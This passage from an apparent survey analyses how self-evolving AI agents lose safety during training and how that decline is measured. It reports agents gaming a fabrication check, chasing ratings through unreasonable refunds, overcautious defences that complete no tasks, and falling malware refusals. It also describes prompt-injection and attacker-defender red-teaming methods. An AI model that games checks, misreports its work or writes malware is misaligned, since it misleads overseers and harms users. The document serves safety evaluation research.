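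Neither reward measures harm, and the package filter only protects the computer that runs the training. Zhao and colleagues found that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment", reported several such cases, and concluded that the method still needs oversight. To know whether training caused such passages, one would need to compare how often the model wrote them before and after training.

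### Safety scores before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues tested four published Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after self-training, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
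| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, which the researchers sent as written, with no attempt to trick the model. SALAD-Bench has about 21,300 prompts. Both come with their own judging models. GPT-4.1 scored responses to HEx-PHI's 300 instructions from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a response that scored 4 for containing prohibited content still passed. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious software. GPT-4o judged the responses and counted only clear refusals as refusals.

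All 14 benchmark scores fell. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, since 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 requests, but not the drops on SALAD-Bench, where the smallest, 5.7 points, is about 1,200 prompts.

The most dramatic result is the fall in refusals on RedCode-Gen, which shows that the model had almost stopped refusing but not how much working malware it would produce. A model that answers a request for a virus with irrelevant or broken code still lowers its refusal rate, and after long training on only coding tasks, a model may write code whatever the request.

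The four starting models are also an odd choice for a study of how models lose safety. They are base models, without the training that teaches a chat assistant to refuse harmful requests, and about a third of their responses on HarmBench were unsafe from the start. They date from 2024 and are small by today's standards.

Judging errors are less of a problem for a comparison than for a single score, provided that the errors stay the same. If a share *u* of the responses is truly unsafe, and the judge flags a share *a* of the unsafe responses and a share *b* of the safe ones, the measured rate is

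$$m = au + b(1-u).$$

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, a true rise of 10 points is measured as a rise of 8, so constant judge errors make the decline in safety look smaller. But if the style of the responses changes during training, the judge's errors may change too. With *u* at 0.3, a rise in *b* from 0.05 to 0.15 would add 7 points to the measured rate even if the responses had become no less safe. In their experiments on memory and tools, Shao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments agreed closely with those of human experts, but other models judged the responses in the table.

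They also repeated the training themselves for 200 steps with the two 7-billion-parameter models and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate fell gradually over the run, with no sudden collapse. Each measurement used 400 requests and has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way, so only the trend is very informative.

Safety also declined in two other self-training systems. AgentGen writes its own environments and planning tasks, and trains Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on attempts to solve them. The model's safe rate fell on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases. This result deserves more weight than its brief treatment suggests, because the starting model was larger and had been through safety training.

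SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It trains on tasks from a second program, which makes them harder as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 tasks in ten categories from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. Before self-training, it refused to add a horrific picture to a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied. The reported average share of cases in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, although the ten published category rates after training average 53.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. With about 14 tasks per category, some of these percentages can't come from the same number of cases before and after, so the two versions were probably not scored on identical sets.

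### Memory and workflow

An agent's safety can also decline while its weights stay the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent, condenses its past attempts into strategies and adds them to its prompt. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 software problems, using Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct, a far larger model that did have safety training. They then gave it the 160 requests from RedCode-Gen.

Without the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) and wrote successful malicious code for one (0.6%). With the strategies, it refused 87 (54.4%) and succeeded on 33 (20.6%). The other 40 responses fell between refusal and success, for example because the code had parts missing.

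This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding a long passage about coding to the prompt. Prompts and set-ups do affect refusal rates. Before evolving, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct refused 36.3% of the same requests in one of the study's set-ups and 46.3% in another. That ten-point gap is much smaller than the 45-point difference, so the strategies probably caused most of the damage, but a prompt with equally long, unrelated coding advice would have been a useful control.

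In another experiment, an agent played a customer-service representative for 100 rounds, remembering its earlier conversations and the ratings they received. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. The test at round 50 gave no warning of this. Ten queries are also too few to measure how often the agent behaves unsafely.

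Changing the workflow can have a similar effect. The optimiser AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on coding problems, and settled on generating three answers and picking the best. The agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step sometimes chose the most detailed answer, which for a malware request is likely to be the most harmful.

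### Did self-generated training cause the decline?

Ordinary training on harmless data also erodes refusals. Qi et al. showed this in 2024 with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same with school mathematics, sentiment labelling and code, and treats it as forgetting, in which new skills overwrite old habits. The size of the effect depends on the examples. He et al. fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples chosen because they pushed its weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same data.

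Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the tasks that the 7-billion-parameter coder model had set itself. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on all the tasks the coder model had solved correctly, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5% for the starting model, 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the self-play data thus lowered the safe rate more than twice as much as self-play itself.

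The result suggests that the training method is one cause, but it can't show whether self-generated tasks are worse than other tasks, because both models trained on self-generated tasks. The table has no comparison with a model trained on other tasks.

| Training method | Safe rate with self-generated tasks | Safe rate with fixed tasks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 63.5% | not measured |
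| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.25% | not measured |

The missing control would train the same starting model with the same reinforcement learning, for the same number of steps, on a fixed set of human-written coding tasks. If its safe rate also fell to about 63%, there would be no reason to attribute the drop to self-generation. Another run could train a fresh model on the tasks from a finished self-play run, in their original order, to test whether it matters that the tasks adapt to the learner. Each version would need several runs, since the differences may be only a few points.

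*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to filling the upper right cell, although with other models and tests. The study tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on fixed mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the share of harmful responses by 3 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25.

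Reinforcement learning made models less safe when the tasks were self-generated but not, on average, when they were fixed. This difference may overstate the effect of self-generation, because the fixed-task average combines models that became less safe with others that improved. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful responses rose for four of the six models trained with reinforcement learning. The biggest rise was from 9.9% to 15.7%, for a model with 32 billion parameters. The two models that improved had both started from a mathematics model that gave harmful responses 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning on fixed tasks therefore also seems to reduce safety somewhat when the starting model is fairly safe, though much less than supervised fine-tuning, which raised the share for the same 32-billion-parameter model to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in another.

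Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when reinforcement learning should leave safety alone. Suppose that the model responds to a prompt by choosing among several ways of answering. Way *r* is safe with probability *s*(*r*) and earns the reward with probability *g*(*r*). Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each way by a weight *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/*β*) and rescales, where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. The safe rate then changes by

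$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

which is zero when safety and reward are unrelated. If a model refuses half the time and complies half the time, and complying has a weight of 3 while refusing has a weight of 1, refusals fall from 50% to 25%.

For a harmful prompt whose responses never earn a reward, all the weights are equal and the formula predicts no change. However, the theory treats each prompt separately. A single network answers all of them, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can spread to another. In Absolute Zero, every task calls for an answer and a response in the wrong format loses a point, so the model never gains by refusing. This may be why its refusals declined, but none of these experiments tests the idea directly.

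### Repeat measurements and longer runs

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) confirmed the decline in models that were safer to begin with. The study applied Absolute Zero's method and a second self-training method, EVOL-RL, to three small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models initially refused between 96% and 99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. After 500 training steps they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The study did not include a training run on fixed tasks, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

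In the longest run, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model refused about 75% of the requests after 500 steps and 61% after 5,000. Its refusal rate fell by roughly 23 points in the first 500 steps and another 14 in the next 4,500, so the decline slowed but did not stop.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. They identify the internal features that drive refusals, which make up less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them during training. With this penalty, the models kept refusing more than 95% of the harmful requests and gained about as much ability as they did without it. However, they also refused harmless requests, in up to 18% of cases at the chosen setting. The paper's reporting is another reason for caution, because it gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, and the same safety score of 69.85% for two different unprotected models. Because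 the method specifically preserves refusals, it should also look best on a test of refusals.

Simple repairs have had mixed results. Shao and colleagues trained an Absolute Zero model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour after its self-training, which raised its safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64%. For SE-Agent, they added a note to the prompt saying that the memories were only for reference. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the 99.4% of the agent without memory. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) had more success with a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after harmless reasoning training. Mixing as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning into the training reduced the success rate of attacks to a low level. Yet in about 37% of the model's safe responses, its reasoning still contained arguments for complying. A benchmark that scores only the final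 response would not detect these.

### Tests that measure and tests that select

The decline in Absolute Zero's HarmBench score is credible partly because its training never used HarmBench, so the model had no opportunity to learn how to do well on it. A fixed benchmark loses this advantage when a search selects agents by their scores on it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Like the Red Queen Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of self-editing agents. It tests each new agent on coding problems and archives those that still work and can still edit code. It picks parents for the next agents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

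In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a problem in which agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool they had never run. A program checked for such fabrications, and its score guided the search. One variant scored highly without fixing the problem. This kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see how the check worked.

Because the check was a fixed test with a consistent scale, the high score looked like a clear improvement over earlier versions. If the check had not influenced which agents survived, nothing would have favoured a variant that fooled it, although picking the best of many scores would still have inflated the result. A developer who responds to reports of misevolution by adding HarmBench to the training reward would likewise turn a measurement into a target. After that, a rise in the HarmBench score would be hard to interpret, unlike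 the fall that prompted the change.

Developers' own choices can also introduce selection. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty after comparing refusals at several settings. This selection is mild because it involves a handful of settings rather than thousands of agents, but it makes the later scores slightly less independent of the method than they appear.

### What the benchmarks leave out

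The customer-service agent's refunds are an example of harm that standard benchmarks don't cover. No user asked for anything forbidden, and the agent didn't break a rule that a list of harmful requests would contain. Shao and colleagues had to write their own 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance to study this behaviour, and they could do so only because they already suspected that agents would chase high ratings. The "uh-oh moment" also came from reading a model's reasoning on coding tasks, which a benchmark of harmful requests would not have included.

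Standard benchmarks also provide little information about danger from attackers. In the HarmBench test, the researchers gave the model each request as written. An evolved model might respond safely to 60% of these requests but to far fewer when someone rephrases them cleverly.

A July 2025 survey of self-evolving agents found no benchmark that followed safety over a long evolution. *SEABench* (2026) now does this for agents that keep the same weights and change only their memory or skills. It follows them over long sequences of tasks and tries to trace each failure to the change that caused it. It criticises the misevolution study for comparing overall scores before and after evolution, which can't rule out chance or unrelated causes.

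Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, built a benchmark of 525 tasks for agents that save procedures from past work as reusable skills. In each of its 25 episodes, malicious tasks alternate with related harmless ones. The benchmark then starts a new session, which keeps only the saved skills, and gives the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session without the malicious instruction. These agents had been given malicious tasks, whereas SE-Agent had only fixed software bugs. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes a test closer to SE-Agent's situation, in which a household agent gathers experience only from harmless tasks and then receives a separate set of harmful instructions.

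The gap has narrowed less for agents that retrain their own weights. The measurements over 200 and 5,000 steps come from running ordinary refusal benchmarks during or after training. Those benchmarks test whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, so an agent could learn to cut corners on permitted tasks and still keep a perfect score throughout.

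## Can a safety test evolve with the agents and still measure safety?

A fixed safety test becomes less useful when agents start causing harm in ways it doesn't cover, or when they all score so close to 100% that it can barely tell them apart. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read.

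Making the test harder solves this but makes the scores difficult to compare. *AgenticEval* (2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into test questions and then writes harder questions based on a model's failures. Scores fell from one iteration to the next as the questions got harder, but they would also have fallen if the models had become less safe.

To separate the two explanations, a developer has to keep the old agents and the old tests. The table shows safe responses in an invented example.

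| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 90% | 60% |
| New agent | 92% | 75% |

A developer who gives each agent only the test in use at the time sees the score fall from 90% to 75%, although the new agent is safer on both tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends recording the evaluator's version along with the agent's, and keeping some safety tests fixed throughout.

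Even the full table may make the new agent look safer than it is. If the developer built the new test from cases that the old agent failed, that test concentrates on the old agent's weaknesses. An equally unsafe agent with different weaknesses would score higher. A fair comparison requires a new search for each agent's failures.

Updating a benchmark doesn't guarantee lasting progress. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses benchmarks that alternate between collecting new data against the current model and retraining the model. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Another design guarantees more progress but is much more complex.

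### OpenART: a fixed rule in a changing environment

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the definition of harm fixed and changes only the agent's surroundings. Each scenario in its system, OpenART, has a harmless task, an environment to do it in, and a hidden "safety contract" that defines which outcomes are unsafe. In one example, the agent has to write a weekly report on changes to a cloud platform without exposing protected records. A search program then alters parts of the environment, such as files, tools or stored memories, runs the same task again, and uses the evaluator's verdict to choose the next change. Because the contract stays the same, failures are judged by the same standard in every round.

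A language model built the scenarios from a collection of about 590,000 tools and instruction files. It kept a scenario only if the task would run and the evaluator could tell a controlled safe outcome from a controlled unsafe one. This left 10,513 scenarios in 50 areas of work. A typical scenario takes 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in the most similar earlier benchmark.

People then checked a sample of the evaluators and found 99.3% of them correct. If the sample was representative, about 74 scenarios have a faulty evaluator, too few to change an average much. But they checked only whether each evaluator works. The instructions for writing scenarios define unsafe behaviour as private material leaking into something public, so an agent that deleted its source files after writing a clean report could still pass.

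Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with five models each, for a total of 75 configurations. They counted a failure only when both the evaluator and a separate judging model confirmed it. The failure rate across all configurations was 85.0%.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failure rate under adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% |
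| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% |

The program around the model also mattered. The average failure rate was 59.1% for Aider and 90.3% for OpenCode. Aider's lower rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 71% of ordinary tasks. The tests also differed, because the search could alter seven kinds of material in OpenCode and only five in Aider. But this can't explain all the variation between programs, since Copilot CLI, with five, failed more often than OpenClaw, with seven.

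Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compare the full search with a simpler one that had the same budget but changed only the agent's written instructions. The full search produced a failure rate 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points higher in the simplest scenarios and 17.2 to 17.6 points higher in the most complex ones. The ranges cover two measures of complexity, the number of tool calls and the longest chain of dependent steps. Simple tests can therefore miss most of the difference between a thorough search and a narrow one.

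The timing of the failures may help explain this. In runs that went wrong, the agent typically read the altered material 23% of the way through and took its first unsafe action at 64%. The median gap was 37 actions, and in at least three quarters of these runs it was 20 or more. A test that stopped 15 actions after the agent read the altered material would have missed most of these failures.

### Self-RedTeam: an attacker and a defender that learn together

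In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model as both attacker and defender, using a system called Self-RedTeam. As attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. A frozen judging model, WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything. The attacker gains what the defender loses.

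Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game. The judge's reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and a refusal counts as safe. If the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt *y*

$$r(y, \pi_D^*(y)) \ge 0,$$

where *π<sub>D</sub>\** is the defender's policy at equilibrium. Suppose instead that there were a prompt to which the defender gives an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Since an attacker at equilibrium can't do better than it already does, the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could refuse everything and get at least 0, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

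Like the minimax-regret theorem for PAIRED, the result doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They think the defender's answers becoming almost 100% harmless during training suggests that it came close. But this in-loop score is weak evidence, because in one of their own controls, a defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks also became almost perfectly harmless in training, then did worse on outside tests.

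The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, but language models usually choose at random among many possible answers. For such a defender, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten and earns 0.5 for a useful answer the other nine times would meet this weaker condition, with an average reward of 0.35.

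As with regret, the most important limit is that "safe" means whatever the judge labels safe. If WildGuard labelled some kind of dangerous advice harmless, a defender at equilibrium could give that advice every time. The attacker would get no reward for eliciting it, and so would have no incentive to ask for it.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on outside benchmarks before and after training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

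| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench (attacks prepared in advance) | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR (an attacker that revises a single message) | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming (an attacker that plans a conversation) | 76% | 66% |

HarmBench looks easy here partly because its attacks were generated against 22 older models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attackers that adapted to the model succeeded more often. Training helped least against X-Teaming, whose successes fell only from 38 in 50 to 33, probably because the attacker in training could send only one message. The WildJailbreak result is less independent than the others because the training requests came from another part of the same dataset. Some models also answered fewer harmless requests after training. A version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed answered 99.2% of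 harmless but suspicious-looking requests before Self-RedTeam and 80.6% afterwards.

The defender might have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. To check, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained copy on 8 of 11 safety measures. Attack rates also fell on PAIR and X-Teaming, where other models judged the conversations. These results are good evidence against a trick that works on only one judge, but weaker evidence against blind spots that judging models share, which Zhou's experiment with three model families suggests can be large.

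*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also trains an attacker and a defender together, but its judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. The researchers expect this to be harder to exploit, but it is less useful for measuring safety because the better response may still be harmful.

### Evolution Under Fire: a fixed model inside changing software

An agent's model can stay fixed while the software around it, called a harness, evolves. The harness determines what the model reads, which tools it can use and which of its actions need checking. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolve harnesses on a fixed benchmark, evolve prompt injections that break the best ones, and then use those injections to guide further harness evolution. The evaluator never changes. An evolved injection counts only if the attack succeeds and the agent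 still completes the user's task, so an injection that simply makes the agent crash doesn't count.

The method never combines risk and usefulness into one score. A harness can produce offspring only if it keeps at least 80% of the initial harness's successes on each measure of usefulness. Among those that qualify, the program picks parents with the best trade-offs between the measures. The 80% always refers to the initial harness, so small losses of usefulness can't keep adding up over generations, as losses on the Red Queen system's anchor can.

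On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attacked tasks, the evolved harness for GPT-4o-mini cut the rate of successful attacks from 50.4% to 3.0%. The agent also completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, one more than before. On Agent-SafetyBench, with a small Qwen2.5 model, the failure rate fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but the share of helpful answers fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. When the GPT-4o-mini harness was used with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without further evolution, the rate of successful attacks fell from 32.1% to 0.9%.

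The table compares this transferred harness with earlier defences on the same model. The last column shows how many of the 82 prompt injections from the evolutionary search succeeded.

| Harness | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Benchmark attacks that succeeded (of 560) | Evolved attacks that succeeded (of 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 41 | 180 | 58 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 1 | 0 | 2 |
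| ROPE | 27 | 25 | 3 |
| Evolved | 39 | 5 | 15 |

CaMeL has a perfect safety record on this test because the agent completes nothing. A single score that combined safety and usefulness could hide this. For agents that stop when a task looks unsafe, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* similarly recommends that developers separately report how often the agent rightly gives up on impossible tasks and how often it wrongly gives up on feasible ones.

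The evolved harness let through 0.9% of the benchmark attacks but 18% of the evolved ones. Neither figure is a clean external measurement. Although the benchmark is fixed, the search used its 560 cases to select harnesses, so the benchmark score is in-loop. The fall from 50.4% to 3.0% is far too large to be luck, but the 3.0% is probably somewhat too low. Moving the harness to a new model still tests it on the same cases.

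The 82 evolved attacks have the opposite bias, since each was included because it broke some harness from the search. ROPE, which the search never attacked, blocks more of them than the evolved harness does, although it does worse on the benchmark. Blocking more of these attacks doesn't make ROPE the safer of the two. Wang and colleagues don't treat the set as held-out data. When they replayed the attacks against four harnesses running on GPT-4o-mini, 43 of the 82 worked on all four, so many of the weaknesses are general.

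The evolved attacks improved the search. With the same starting point and budget, the search that used them found four useful harnesses with attack rates of 5.7% or less, while the search without them found one.

### Why a failure rate depends on the search

A search that finds a failure shows that the agent can fail in that situation, but a search with a limited budget can miss failures. The share of scenarios in which a search finds a failure is therefore a lower bound on the share in which the agent can fail. That share is probably much higher than the agent's failure rate in ordinary use, because most users aren't looking for ways to break it.

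In this invented example, agent A fails in 1% of attempts in every scenario, and agent B fails in 3%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *p* is the failure rate per attempt.

| Attempts per scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% |

Suppose A's developer makes 200 attempts per scenario and B's developer makes 20. They report failure rates of 87% and 46%, so B appears much safer, although it fails three times as often per attempt. If customers or regulators compare the two figures, developers have a reason to make fewer attempts.

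Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack rates often differ in this way. Some count single attempts, and others count a success if any of several attempts works. The paper compares this to a medical trial that sets the three-year survival rate under one treatment against the two-year rate under another, a comparison that no sample size would make meaningful. It argues that two attack rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, under suitable assumptions about the attacker, and each is a valid measurement of its quantity.

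Equal budgets are necessary for a fair comparison, but one budget may not be enough. Suppose agent C always fails in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the others. With one attempt per scenario, C fails in 10% of scenarios and A in 1%. With 20 attempts, C still fails in 10%, but A fails in 18%. Someone worried about a single unlucky encounter would prefer A, and someone worried about a persistent attacker would prefer C. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) therefore measures how long an attacker takes to get the first failure, within a limit on the number of strategies and messages per strategy, and produces a curve of how failures build up with effort.

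Sometimes developers can predict part of the curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Rearranged, it puts the share of prompts that still resist after *N* attempts at about

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, and *α* and *β* describe how the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the method used results at a budget of 200 attempts to predict that an attacker would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of prompts. The true number was 484. Such a forecast applies to more attempts of the same kind and can't anticipate a new kind of attack.

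The skill of the attacker can matter as much as the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested human attackers and GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, on the same set of prompt-injection scenarios. The human attackers found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. In OpenART, removing parts of the search method while keeping the same budget lowered the failure rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro from 94.7% to as low as 81.6%.

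All of this assumes that the failures are real. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of safe attempts at random, a safe agent will appear to fail at least once in 87% of scenarios when each is attempted 200 times. A long search therefore needs a more accurate evaluator than a short one. OpenART sensibly requires a second judge to confirm each failure, but this helps less if both judges make the same mistakes.

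### Who checks an overseer that evolves?

Some developers want to make the evolving adversary a permanent part of oversight. Wallace and colleagues argue that human testing is too slow to keep up with more capable models and that automated testing should improve as they do. They trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defender models and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. They plan to repeat this with stronger attackers while also using human testers, outside testers and monitoring.

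GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is impressive, but GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it had no chance to adapt to the new defenses. KataGo's defenders also beat the attackers they had trained against and then lost to new ones. A stronger test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself. The 0.05% is also an average per attempt. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

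An overseer that keeps changing is subject to the Red Queen effect. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its tasks and the overseer catches 90% of the failures, so it reports a 9% failure rate. Later, the agent fails in 15% of its tasks, but the overseer catches only 40% of the failures. The reported rate drops to 6%, so the agent looks safer.

To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure the overseer separately. One way is to plant known faults in copies of the agent and count how many the overseer finds. If it finds 40 of 100, the developer can divide the reported 6% by 0.4 to get the true rate of 15%, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. The planted faults serve as an anchor for the overseer and, like any anchor, cover only what people have thought of.

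Outside testers can check the overseer too, even if they find far fewer failures than it does. Suppose they find 20 failures without knowing the overseer's results, and the overseer had already found 15 of them. It probably catches about three quarters of the failures that people can find. The five it missed deserve more attention than the 15 it found, particularly if they have something in common.

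The overseer should also differ from the agent it checks. In Self-RedTeam, attacker and defender share the same weights, so the attacker may never try an approach that the defender would fail to recognise as dangerous. OpenAI trains GPT-Red separately from the models it releases, which reduces this risk, though both come from the same company and may share training data and assumptions. Someone outside the company could independently train an attacker with the same budget as GPT-Red. If it found many failures that GPT-Red had missed, that would be a reason to distrust a low failure rate measured with GPT-Red alone.

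## When does a past safety result stop applying?

A safety test covers only one version of an agent, but its result can still provide some evidence about later versions. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer chose and tested the agent, and on how large the changes are.

### What 300 clean trials show

Say an agent has completed 300 test tasks without causing harm. If it fails with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At *p* = 1% that chance is 4.9%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the limit is

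$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the evaluator notices every failure, and that the test covers the agent's real work. If the 300 trials are 30 tasks attempted ten times each, and the agent always fails or always succeeds on a given task, they amount to 30 trials and the limit is nearly 10%. If the evaluator notices only 60% of failures, the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%. The mix of tasks matters most. If the test left out a kind of task that makes up a tenth of the agent's real work, the agent could fail every one of those tasks, and its overall failure rate could be almost 11% even after 300 trials without a failure.

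A past safety result remains useful after the agent changes, provided the developer can measure the change. If a new version acts differently from the old one in at most 2% of tasks, its failure rate can't exceed the old rate by more than two percentage points, so a limit of 1% rises to 3%. The developer can check the 2% by running both versions on the same 150 tasks and finding no difference in what they do. This is easy because nobody has to judge whether an action was harmful. If each of the two limits has 95% confidence, the combined limit has only 90%. The increases also add up, so after ten such changes the limit is 21% and the original test is nearly useless.

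### The best of fifty

A search that tests many agents and keeps the high scorers inflates the survivors' scores, even when nobody cheats. If 50 agents each behave safely 90% of the time and each is tested on 100 cases, chance typically moves a score about three points up or down. The highest score will be about 96% on average, although the agent that earned it is no safer than the rest.

| Candidates, all with a true safe rate of 90% | Average best score on 100 cases | Average best score on 1,000 cases |
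|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% |

Longer tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In practice, the candidates' true rates also differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the lead is real, but the winning score alone isn't enough to separate the real part from the noise.

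The remedy is to test the winner again on new cases that weren't used to choose it. In the example, its score on the new cases would average 90%. The same applies when choosing the best checkpoint of a training run, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did for the models they reported for SPADE.

A pass mark has the same weakness as a ranking. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without failing. If a developer tests 20 such agents one after another, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

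### Why a held-out test wears out

Developers usually keep a held-out set of cases for the final test. It works the first time. But if the selected agent does badly and the developer goes back for another candidate, the developer is now using the held-out set to choose agents too. After 50 rounds, it is no better than the test it was meant to check.

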